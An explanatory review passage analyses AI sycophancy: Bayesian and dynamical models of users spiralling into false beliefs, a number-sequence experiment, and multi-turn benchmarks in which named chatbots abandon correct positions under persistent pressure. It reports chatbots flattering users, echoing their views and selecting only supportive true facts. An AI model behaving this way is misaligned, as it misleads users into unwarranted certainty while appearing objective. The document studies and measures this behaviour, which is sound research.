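Suppose the user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). They sample one hypothesis, h*, from these probabilities and tell the chatbot what it is. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and replies with an example from the real world. After many such examples, the user settles on the hypothesis that predicts the world best. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example, d₁, from p(d | h*), the distribution the world would follow if h* were right. The user assumes the example came from the real world and applies Bayes' rule.

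To find the user's average belief after this reply, multiply the belief that each possible example would produce by how often the chatbot gives that example, and add up:

average new belief in h = Σ [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / p(d₁ | d₀)] × p(d₁ | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The term p(d₁ | d₀) appears twice, for two different reasons. In the denominator it is how likely the user thought the example was before seeing it, averaged over their hypotheses. Outside the brackets it is how often the chatbot really gives that example, averaged over the hypotheses users might voice. The two are equal because the chatbot generates its examples from the user's own beliefs. They cancel, and since the probabilities of all examples under h add up to 1, the old belief is all that remains.

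Under Chandra and colleagues' probabilities, a user who is 60% confident in the false answer voices it 60% of the time. An example drawn from the false answer supports it with probability 0.6, and an example drawn from the other answer supports the false answer with probability 0.4. The next example therefore supports the false answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it does, the user's confidence rises to 69.2%, and otherwise it falls to 50%. The user's average confidence after the example is still 60% (0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%).

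Yet each user grows more certain. Batista and Griffiths argue that users who keep receiving examples of their own hypothesis become more confident in it, just as real data would make them more confident in the truth. This still holds if the user picks a new hypothesis before every reply, because the sequence of examples has the same probabilities as if the user had picked one hypothesis at the start and the chatbot had generated every example from it. The user eventually becomes convinced of a random hypothesis, and the chance of it being any particular one equals the probability the user initially gave it.

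If 1,000 users each give a false claim a 10% chance, then after a long enough conversation about 100 will be sure it is true and 900 will be sure it is false. The average is still 10%, so a survey comparing average belief before and after would find no change, even though every user has become certain without learning anything.

To detect such an effect, a researcher could measure how spread out beliefs have become, or sort people by the view they first expressed. In the two-answer case, users at 50% who voice the false answer average 52% after one reply, and those who voice the true one average 48%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found its depolarising effect by sorting participants this way. Its chatbot raised some points against the user's leaning, though it gave 63% more arguments for it than against it. In Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, a sycophantic reply never contradicts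 the view the user has just voiced.

In Batista and Griffiths's model, a user who starts out 60% confident in a view ends up certain of it 60% of the time. In Chandra and colleagues' model with π = 1, the figure is 74%, because the chatbot always backs the view the user voices. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot backs it only as often as honest data would if the view were right. This milder bias is harder to detect because the user sees each kind of example exactly as often as they expect, so the replies offer no clue that anything is wrong.

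### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people in this kind of task guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and then look at examples that fit the guess. Because these examples also fit the true rule, they seem to confirm the guess without really testing it.

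In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. After the first and second rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose that sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
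| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about which sequences to give, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

People who got random examples found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. This fits the theory, in which only data chosen independently of the user's hypothesis lead to the truth. People with a chatbot designed to contradict them found the rule only about half as often as those who got random examples, perhaps because its sequences also depended on their guess. For example, someone who guesses "goes up by two" and sees 2-8-14 can switch to "goes up by the same amount each time" and still be wrong.

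The comparisons between the other groups gave weaker evidence. Contrary to prediction, sequences chosen to fit the guess did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than sequences chosen to contradict it (p = 0.14). The default chatbot led to fewer discoveries than the contradicting sequences, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043 in a one-sided test), and the 95% confidence interval is consistent with no difference. The comparison with random examples, which gave the most striking result, was exploratory and not preregistered.

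Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot behaves like one told to confirm the user's guess. The two groups did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.69) or confidence (p = 0.16), and both differences passed an equivalence test. But for discovery, any gap of up to 11.9 percentage points counted as equivalent. That margin is twice the default group's discovery rate and larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and contradicting groups, which Batista and Griffiths treat as a real difference. The data are compatible with the default and confirming chatbots being alike, but too imprecise to establish it.

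Uneven dropout is a smaller worry. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guess, and some may have given up because their guesses kept failing. If a similar share of the random group gave no final rule, counting them all as failures would lower the group's discovery rate from 29.5% to about 25%, still far above the other groups' rates.

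The confidence results support the direction the theory predicts more than they show a spiral. With the default chatbot, confidence rose by 5.4 points over the three rounds, a small but significant increase. Among people who never found the rule, those who saw sequences that fit their wrong answer became 10.5 points more confident in it, while those who saw contradicting sequences became 15.8 points less confident. Confidence may have had little room to rise. It fell by 56.8 points in the random group, so it must have averaged at least that much at the start, and the other groups probably began at a similar level because everyone started from the same three numbers.

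By far the largest effect is that the default chatbot's users did not lose confidence as people given random examples did. Most people given random examples did not find the rule either, but they learned that their first idea was wrong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found a similar pattern in its studies of everyday tasks. People who discussed an opinion with the accuracy-first chatbot were more likely to lose confidence than people who used the ordinary one, although the two groups changed their opinions about equally often. In a short conversation, a sycophantic chatbot may do most of its harm by leaving people as confident as before.

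The sequences that fitted a participant's guess also had to satisfy the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without saying anything false. However, the experiment lasted about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer.

### Would real users make the same mistake?

Both models require a user who doesn't correct for the chatbot's bias. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants to describe the chatbot they had used, 7% of those with the sycophantic version spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% with the other version. In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

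Some people notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a problem with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. One participant said the agreement made them skeptical of its answers. Others noticed a difference but attributed it to formatting or tone, and one blamed their own questions for the chatbot's failure to suggest alternatives. Even suspicion may not be enough. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. In the simulations, warning users or restricting the bot to true facts lowers the rate of spiralling but doesn't eliminate the added risk.

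People can also fail to correct for filtered information even when they know exactly how it was filtered. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) gave each student one of six numbers and asked them to estimate an average. The students then saw mainly the numbers of computer players that were on the same side of 100 as their own. They had to pass a quiz on this rule, so they could work out roughly what was missing. In one task, the visible numbers averaged 130, and allowing for the hidden ones gave 110. The median answer was 128, compared with 110 in a control group that also received rough versions of the hidden numbers.

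About 40% of Enke's students corrected for the filtering almost perfectly, most of the rest answered as if the hidden numbers did not exist, and few were in between. If chatbot users divide in the same way, the unsuspecting user in the models describes many people well but many others poorly, and an average over both groups would describe hardly anyone. Most students corrected for the missing numbers when their attention was drawn to them, but not when they were shown that other participants had reached different answers. This suggests that a friend's disagreement may not break a spiral. In the version of the study published in 2020, the information source openly based what it showed on the participant's first guess, much as a sycophantic chatbot does, and Enke again found that a substantial fraction of people relied only on the information they were shown.

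The user in the models also counts every reply as new evidence, but real chatbots often restate a point in different words. If twelve supportive replies contain only three independent reasons, each worth a factor of 1.5, the user should be 77% confident, not 99%. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count overlapping messages twice. On a scale where 0 means a full correction for the overlap and 1 means none, the median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without. In a simpler version of the task the median was 0, so people can avoid the error when they have little else to keep track of, but a long chat gives them a lot to keep track of.

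A user can also mistake their own evidence for new support when a chatbot repeats it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats what they know and what an AI tells them as independent when the two overlap, and so takes agreement as corroboration. Assuming independence does no harm when there is no overlap, but when a user explains a theory to a chatbot and it restates the theory in better prose, the overlap is nearly complete.

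The restriction to two answers, with a user who starts at 50%, strongly affects the result. Few people begin by thinking it as likely as not that reality is a simulation. Chandra and colleagues note that spirals become rarer if the user starts out closer to the truth. Such a user mostly voices the truth, and the bot agrees. In the exact solution at π = 0.8, 44% of users who initially give the false answer a 50% chance become certain of it, compared with 23% of those who start at 40%, 10% of those who start at 31%, and 0.2% of those who start at 12%.

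But this protection depends on the user voicing views in proportion to how much they believe them. People often ask about an idea because it is strange. Suppose the user who starts at 12% brings up the false answer in every message, and the bot treats each mention as the user's opinion. At π = 0.8, 88% of replies then support it, and the user reaches 99% after about 22 turns on average. For unlikely beliefs, the user's choice of topic may matter more than their initial beliefs. Batista and Griffiths's model allows any number of hypotheses, but it also assumes that the user voices each one in proportion to how much they believe it.

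Users may also distort the evidence themselves. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who repeatedly chooses among several options and tends to perceive a failure as a success when they already think well of the option. The paper proves that this person has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever, even though they apply Bayes' rule faithfully to what they perceive. The proof requires that the chance of noticing a failure shrink faster than the person's remaining doubt. After t apparent successes, that doubt is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the chances of noticing a failure have a finite sum over all future rounds, and the person may never notice one. The theorem shows that a person can get trapped without any help from a chatbot, though it doesn't establish how large the risk is. A chatbot that also hid failures would leave fewer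 for them to notice.

Even if the unsuspecting user is vulnerable to sycophancy, people may not be, although Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people can resist it. The unsuspecting user shifts their belief after each message as far as Bayes' rule recommends, whereas people often barely respond to what they hear, as in Chacoma and Zanette's experiment. Responding too little is a flaw in reasoning, but here it protects people. Someone who shifted only half as far on each message would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99% confidence, instead of 12.

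Neither model includes anyone else for the user to talk to. A friend might correct the user's false belief or adopt it. Konigsberg adds a ten-round conversation between the user and a friend who assumes the user is an ordinary honest source. If the user first talked to a fully sycophantic bot, the friend's confidence in the truth ends up 11.4 percentage points lower on average than if the bot had been impartial.

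Finally, a Bayesian user gives old replies as much weight as new ones, so r would be exactly 1 even without feedback, and any feedback raises it above 1. If a tenth of the user's log-odds faded each turn, as in the first column of the earlier example, r for a user near 50% would be about 0.9 + 0.2π, which exceeds 1 only if the bot is sycophantic in more than about half of its replies.

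## Is there a tipping point beyond which a belief sustains itself?

In theory there can be a tipping point, provided that beliefs fade without support. By the author's calculation, the Bayesian user who forgets a tenth of their log-odds each turn tends to settle near 98% confidence in one answer or the other when talking to a fully sycophantic bot. At 98%, forgetting removes 0.39 log-odds per turn and the bot's almost constant agreement restores the same amount, so the belief lasts as long as the conversation. If fewer than about two thirds of the bot's replies are sycophantic, they can't offset both the forgetting and the honest replies, and a false belief drifts back towards the truth.

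A tipping point, in this sense, is a parameter value beyond which a belief sustains itself instead of fading. Many scientists use the phrase more loosely. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) recommend it for any case where positive feedback drives accelerating change to a new state. They describe two ways this can start. Conditions may change until the old state is no longer stable, as when rising nutrient levels turned a clear Dutch lake murky in the late 1960s. Or conditions may stay the same while something pushes the system too far, as when a severe winter kills much of a population. For a chatbot user, the condition might be how sycophantic the chatbot is, and the push might be one night of extravagant praise.

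### A belief with two resting places

The model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* allows for both. It follows H, the user's log-odds on a false claim, through continuous time. For a user with no leaning of their own,

rate of change of H = a·H − 2k·sinh H

The term a·H is the push from the chatbot. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery, so a is zero if either factor is zero.

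The other term pulls the user back to 50%. It comes from assuming that, without the chatbot, the user switches between the two views at random, at the same rate k in each direction. (The paper calls this rate r, but here r already stands for the share of a push that survives a turn.) The function sinh H, defined as (e^H − e^−H)/2, is almost equal to H near zero but grows exponentially for larger H.

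The right-hand side is therefore about (a − 2k)·H close to 50%. Any lean shrinks if a is below 2k. Above 2k, the lean grows until the exponential pull matches the chatbot's push. With k = 0.5, the tipping point is at a = 1. At a = 0.9, the user returns to 50% from any starting point. At a = 1.2, a user who starts just above 50% settles near 74%, and one who starts just below settles near 26%. At a = 2, they settle near 90% and 10%.

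Past the tipping point, the belief's upper resting place rises gradually with a rather than jumping. At a = 1.01 it is only 56%. Holding a user at 99% would take an a of about 10.8, almost eleven times the threshold. The paper nevertheless describes any H above zero as leaning towards delusion, so its "delusional" state includes people who are barely more convinced than not.

Few people are exactly balanced, so the model also allows different switching rates, k1 towards the false view and k2 towards the true one:

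rate of change of H = a·H + k1(1 + e^−H) − k2(1 + e^H)

Without a chatbot, this user settles at a probability of k1/(k1 + k2). The table gives the author's solutions for the balanced user and for one who leans slightly towards the false claim (k1 = 0.6, k2 = 0.4).

| a | Balanced user settles at | Leaning user settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 74% or 26% | 86% |
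| 2 | 90% or 10% | 93%, or 16% if they start below 39% |

If the chatbot slowly becomes more sycophantic, the leaning user's confidence climbs smoothly from 60% to 93% without passing a tipping point. The textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology* explains that a symmetrical split of this kind, called a pitchfork bifurcation, is fragile because any tilt distorts it. So in this model, a developer would find no safe level of sycophancy for people already inclined towards a false belief, because each increase strengthens that belief.

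When a = 2, a user who leans slightly towards the truth (k1 = 0.4, k2 = 0.6) can settle at either 7% or 84% confidence in the false belief, and the dividing line is 61%. If they start at 50%, the chatbot's echoing makes them more confident in the truth. But if a persuasive video lifts them above 61%, the same echoing carries them to 84% and holds them there. The upper resting point exists only when a is above about 1.68. More sycophancy therefore makes it possible for this user to get stuck in the false belief, but doesn't move them into it on its own.

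### Why leaving takes more evidence than staying out

Suppose the balanced user at a = 2 also receives steady outside evidence against the claim. If they are still at 50%, any amount moves them to the true side. If they have already settled at 90%, moving them there takes evidence worth 0.90 log-odds per unit of time. Weaker evidence lowers their confidence, but never below 79%. Slightly stronger evidence lowers it to about 8%, and they stay on the true side even if the evidence then stops. At a = 1.2, a steady 0.08 would be enough to move a settled user to the true side.

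Evidence that arrives all at once has to bring the user's confidence in the belief below 50%. For a user who is 90% confident, that takes about 2.2 log-odds of evidence, or six facts in Chandra and colleagues' model. A single fact would have been enough for a user at 50%.

This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and psychologists have looked for it in ordinary attitudes. In the model the textbook describes, people who care little about an issue change their minds gradually as information comes in, while people who care a lot resist new information and then switch suddenly. *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes* (van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt, 2003) found support for such a model in large data sets on political attitudes. According to the textbook, however, it is very hard to catch a jump in records of one person's attitude over time.

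The quality of the information a chatbot finds varies, and the echo-trap model represents this as random noise in the user's belief. This noise can move a user across the dividing line. In one set of 50 simulated runs, users started within 0.05 log-odds of 50%, and some ended on the false side and others on the true side.

Noise also blurs the tipping point. By the author's calculation, using the noise level from another of the paper's simulations, the balanced user at a = 1.2 is only about 1.6 times as likely to be near 74% as near 50%. At a = 2, the ratio is above 20,000. A researcher surveying users just past the threshold would probably see one broad spread of opinion rather than two separate groups.

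A chatbot can push users past the threshold without saying anything false. In the model, a factual sycophant says only true things but selects those that favour the user's view. This has the same effect as raising a, because the sycophant's choice of facts follows H just as flattery does.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, put the same equation into a social network where a few well-connected people learn the truth and ignore pressure to conform. Contact with these people reduces the effective value of a. The false belief can trap the rest only if

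C = (a − reduction)/(2√(k1·k2))

is at least 1. But the settings listed for their first simulation (a = 1, with switching rates of 0.8 and 0.4) give a C of at most 0.88. By the paper's own condition, those users have only one resting place, and their move towards the truth is a smooth slide and not an escape from a trap.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A threshold can also arise when nobody prefers flattery. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) derive one in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* by assuming that people and an AI mistakenly treat each other's reports as independent evidence.

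In one model, a group tries to estimate an unknown number. Each member takes a noisy measurement every round, hears what others believe and how sure they are, and combines all of this using Bayes' rule. A member's certainty can be expressed as a number of measurements, so a belief worth ten is as precise as the average of ten independent measurements.

Suppose a user makes an estimate from ten measurements and shares it with an AI that has taken none. The AI adopts the estimate and repeats it when asked. The user mistakes this for a second opinion and becomes as confident as twenty measurements would justify. When the user shares this stronger belief, the AI repeats it, and the user adds those twenty to their own ten to get thirty. The user's confidence could keep growing this way without another measurement.

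People usually discount what others tell them, so the model multiplies each report's claimed precision by a trust level. The AI's trust in each user is λ1, and each user's trust in the AI is λ2. At a level of 1, the listener trusts the other's belief as much as their own, and above 1 they trust it more. Qiu and colleagues arrange all the trust levels in a matrix. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is the factor by which confidence eventually grows with each round of reports.

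If the spectral radius is below 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real measurements arrive at a steady pace. New evidence soon counts for almost nothing, and the estimate locks in at a value that early measurement errors have largely fixed. For one AI and N − 1 users who talk only to it, lock-in happens when

(N − 1)·λ1·λ2 > 1

With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for a belief to sustain itself. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group, which would make the condition harder to meet.

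For a single user, the condition is λ1·λ2 > 1, which is much more demanding. A one-to-one conversation cannot lock in if neither side trusts the other more than itself. But a sycophantic chatbot might well trust the user more than itself. If it gives the user's belief one and a half times the weight of its own (λ1 = 1.5) and the user gives the chatbot's belief 0.8 times the weight of their own (λ2 = 0.8), the product is 1.2, which meets the condition. This product plays the same role as the loop gain in the averaging model, except that the chatbot feeds back the user's confidence rather than their position.

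The table shows how many measurements a single user thinks they have if the AI takes none of its own. The author calculated the figures from the model.

| λ1·λ2 | After 20 real measurements | After 200 real measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 20 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 83 | 1,820 |
| 1.0 | 110 | 10,100 |
| 1.1 | 151 | 3 million |

Even below the threshold, the user becomes badly overconfident. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9, the estimates converged on the truth. At 1.0, they headed towards it but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

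"False" here means only that the estimate isn't exactly right. The error comes from chance in the measurements, so it is equally likely to be in either direction, and nothing draws the user towards what they would like to believe. The error can also be small. In the example with a product of 1.1, the final estimate is typically as accurate as an honest average of about 42 measurements, and with a product of 2, about six. The theorem proves that people's confidence can grow without limit in an estimate that never improves, but not that the estimate will be far from the truth, as the beliefs of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks were.

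Language models do double-count in this way. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reports that only relayed an earlier observation and were labelled as relays in the prompts. Despite the labels, models with ordinary training on the task had shifted by about one log-odds unit on average after eight relays, enough to take a belief from 50% to 73%. Most of the shift came in the first four relays and then it levelled off, whereas exponential growth in confidence would require it to keep getting larger.

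### Simulated users and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 users with the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to test whether lock-in also occurs when beliefs are in words instead of numbers. The simulated users discussed topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each of 200 rounds, they consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1-Nano, which had access to the group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

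The instructions probably contributed to this result. They told the simulated users that the authority had expertise, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, required an unambiguous stance and forbade answering that the issue is complex. The theorem doesn't predict extreme opinions, since its agents average what they hear. The simulated users also received no new evidence, so the runs can't show whether a locked-in group would ignore it.

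Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. But the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The researchers expected this pattern if newer versions had learned from users whom earlier versions had influenced.

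A further analysis followed heavy users individually. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. Even if the feedback is real, it operates through training on many people's messages over months. A narrower range of topics across users is also weak evidence about whether any one user became more certain of something during a chat.

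### How to recognise a tipping point

Neither model's threshold can yet be used to make predictions about a real person, because nobody has measured a, k, λ1 or λ2 in conversations between people and chatbots. The closest evidence on λ2 may be Enke and Zimmermann's finding that the median participant made only about a third of the correction needed for overlapping messages. If that meant a λ2 of 0.68, the chatbot's trust in the user would have to be about 1.5 for a single user to lock in. But their participants were judging computer-generated estimates and weren't talking to something that repeated their own views.

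The pull towards 50% is the part of the echo-trap model that most needs checking. With k = 0.5, someone who is 99% sure of a claim and stops using the chatbot is down to 68% after one unit of time and 57% after two. The paper assumes this pull without fitting it to data, and doesn't define the unit of time in turns or days. Firm beliefs often last for years without reinforcement. If the pull is weaker than the model assumes, the threshold is lower, and if there is no pull, any amount of echoing is enough for a belief to grow.

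In the echo-trap model, indifference to flattery protects users from a chatbot that merely echoes their view, but not from a factual sycophant, because selected facts influence the belief of anyone who gives them weight. Indifference would not help the users in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* either, because their only mistake is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample.

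A sudden change is not enough to establish a tipping point. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* reports that about half of people in therapy have at least one sudden change in their symptoms, for which there are many possible reasons. According to the textbook, a smooth acceleration and a true jump can look exactly the same in a record of one person over time. Two clusters of opinion would not establish a tipping point either, because users in Batista and Griffiths's model also end up certain of different hypotheses, even though the model has no threshold.

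Some researchers look for early warning signs, such as a system taking longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Van Nes and colleagues point out that these signs can appear when conditions change slowly but not when a sudden push causes the shift. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* adds that the signs show up only if researchers measure the right variable often enough before the right kind of transition, and that nobody knows which variables or transitions those are in psychiatry.

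A better test would hold the chatbot's sycophancy constant throughout. Researchers could choose a harmless false claim, use outside evidence to nudge different people to different levels of confidence in it, and then track their beliefs. If beliefs add up what people hear and never fade, everyone should keep moving in the direction of the chatbot's push. If there is one stable level of confidence, everyone should move towards it. Only a tipping point would produce a dividing line, with people above it growing more confident and people below it growing less so. In the earlier example of a user who leans towards the truth, people nudged to 55% would fall back to 7%, while those nudged to 67% would rise to 84%.

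The chatbot would have to echo each person's current view by the same rule, or a difference in its behaviour could create the divide. Researchers would also need enough people to distinguish the pattern from noise, and conversations long enough for beliefs to settle. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, which would let researchers outside the AI companies run randomised experiments while people use chatbots as they normally do.

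## Do chatbots give way more as conversations get longer?

Chatbots give way more often in longer conversations if the user keeps arguing. In a test with up to 25 turns, all seven models had abandoned correct positions in more conversations by turn 25 than by turn 5. But for most of them, the chance of giving way on any single turn fell as the conversation went on. This pattern fits accumulation, with the most easily swayed answers changing first, better than compounding.

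In most of the formal models in the earlier sections, the chatbot's degree of sycophancy, s or π, is the same on turn 50 as on turn 1, and only the user's belief changes. Researchers can test this assumption without human participants by having a program play the user and recording how the chatbot's replies change.

### From one challenge to twenty-five turns

*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, challenging each answer one, three or seven times. Some challenges came from templates, and others contained a false argument written by another model. In one condition, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right 29% of the time after one challenge, 6% after three and 5% after seven. With ten options per question, guessing would have scored 10%. Nearly all of this decline happened by the third challenge, although Liu and colleagues describe such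 declines as compounding.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested models in free-text conversations of five turns. Its benchmark, SYCON Bench, measures the average turn on which a model first departs from the position it should hold (turn of flip) and how often it changes sides (number of flips). In debates where the user only repeated the same sentence of disagreement, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed sides 2.6 times on average. OpenAI's o3-mini hardly ever did, and its turn of flip was 4.97 out of 5. Because the test ends after five turns, that score doesn't show whether o3-mini would hold its position in a longer conversation.

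Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the limit to 25 turns and replaced the script with a simulated user who reacts to each reply. They used 100 questions that rest on a false premise and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. Each turn has three steps:

1. The chatbot answers the user's latest message.
2. A judge model scores how firmly the reply holds the correct position, from 4 (states it and rejects the false claim) to 0 (asserts the false claim as a general truth).
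3. Unless the score is 0, the simulated user picks one of 24 tactics and writes a one-sentence challenge.

The tactics are 23 fallacies, such as appeals to tradition or pity, plus plain disagreement. The simulated user plays someone who sincerely believes the false claim, never concedes, and has to bring something new each time. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and still held firm on turn 9, but gave in on turn 12.

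Only a score of 0 counts as a collapse. A reply that apologises, stops defending the truth or goes along with the premise "for the sake of argument" scores at least 1. The table gives the collapse rates of the four commercial models.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False premises** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
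| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| **Stereotypes** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 54% | 57% | 60% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |

The false-premise rates include two to eight questions per model where the first reply already lacked the correct answer. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to defend a fact against a persistent user.

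A human annotator labelled 100 turns without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88% of them. That is respectable, but errors matter more in a long test because the first verdict of collapse ends the conversation. A judge that wrongly saw a collapse in 1% of replies would end about a fifth of all conversations by turn 25, enough to account for every collapse recorded for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes. The true error rate is probably much lower, since the judge found no collapse in that model's first 500 replies on stereotypes. Another concern is that Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the models tested.

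The rates also depend on the simulated user. With SYCON Bench's fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false premises by turn 5, compared with 50% under the adaptive user. The strength of the model playing the adaptive user mattered mainly in longer conversations. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, the rate was 46% at turn 5 and 75% at turn 25, compared with 50% and 92% with the stronger model.

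### Does each turn make the next one riskier?

If every turn carried the same chance of collapse, whatever came before, the share of conversations surviving 25 turns would be the share surviving five turns, raised to the fifth power. On false premises, Claude Sonnet 5 survived five turns in 58% of conversations. Since 0.58⁵ is about 0.07, it would have collapsed in 93% of them by turn 25, but it collapsed in 74%. The same calculation, which is the author's own, predicts 76% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which collapsed in 65%. Excluding questions that the models got wrong before any pressure raises the predictions to 96% and 80%, which widens both gaps.

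On stereotypes, the method underestimates collapses instead. GPT-5.6 Terra had none in five turns, so a constant rate would imply none in 25, but it collapsed in 20% of the 25-turn conversations. A five-turn test can therefore make a model look more or less robust than it is.

The next table converts the collapse rates on false premises into the average chance per turn that a model gives up a position it still holds. The average starts at turn 2, when the pressure begins.

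| Turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 15% | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| 6–10 | 32% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| 11–15 | 11% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| 16–20 | 6% | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| 21–25 | 0% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

If pressure compounded, with each challenge making the next more effective, these chances should rise. For three of the four models, they don't rise at first, and later they fall. The models didn't necessarily become firmer as the conversation went on, because they give up some answers more easily than others, and those answers drop out of the test early. The later rows cover only the remaining answers, which were harder to shift from the start.

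This sorting is enough to explain Claude Sonnet 5's curve. Suppose a quarter of its answers never change under pressure, and it has the same 15% chance per turn of giving up each of the others. Its collapse rates at turns 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 would be 42%, 60%, 68%, 72% and 74%. The observed rates were 42%, 62%, 70%, 72% and 74%. The quarter and the 15% were chosen to fit the data, so the match shows only that the pressure need not have become more or less effective over time. Some compounding could still be hidden if sorting lowered the average chance of giving up an answer by more than compounding raised it.

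Sorting can't raise the average chance, however, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump from 15% to 32% means that at least some of its answers became easier to change after turn 5, though its later figures rest on only seven remaining conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra shows a smaller rise on stereotypes, with no collapses in the first five turns and ten in the next five. If those ten had been equally likely to fall on any of the nine turns with pressure, the chance of none falling in the first four would be about 0.3%.

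These increases could come from compounding, or the simulated user could have become more persuasive. The user chooses its own tactics and must keep finding new arguments, so its challenges on turn 8 may differ in kind from those on turn 3. Tactics that appeal to emotion were followed by a weaker reply 44% of the time, compared with 20% for tactics based on faulty logic. On false premises, appeals to pity were followed by a weaker reply 80% of the time. A researcher could separate the two explanations by sending the same challenges in a different order.

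Tang and colleagues also found that a drop in the judge's score does not reliably predict a collapse. If small concessions made larger ones easier, such drops should often lead to one. GPT-5.6 Terra did not collapse in 35 of the false-premise conversations, but in 31 of those its position had at some point fallen sharply or stayed weak for two turns in a row.

Even 25 turns are too few to predict what happens in a conversation of several hundred. If Claude Sonnet 5 never gives up the remaining quarter of its answers, its collapse rate will stay near 75%. If it keeps giving up answers at the rate of the last five turns, its collapse rate will reach about 91% by turn 100. The difference between these forecasts is based on only two collapses in those five turns.

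### Giving way without being convinced

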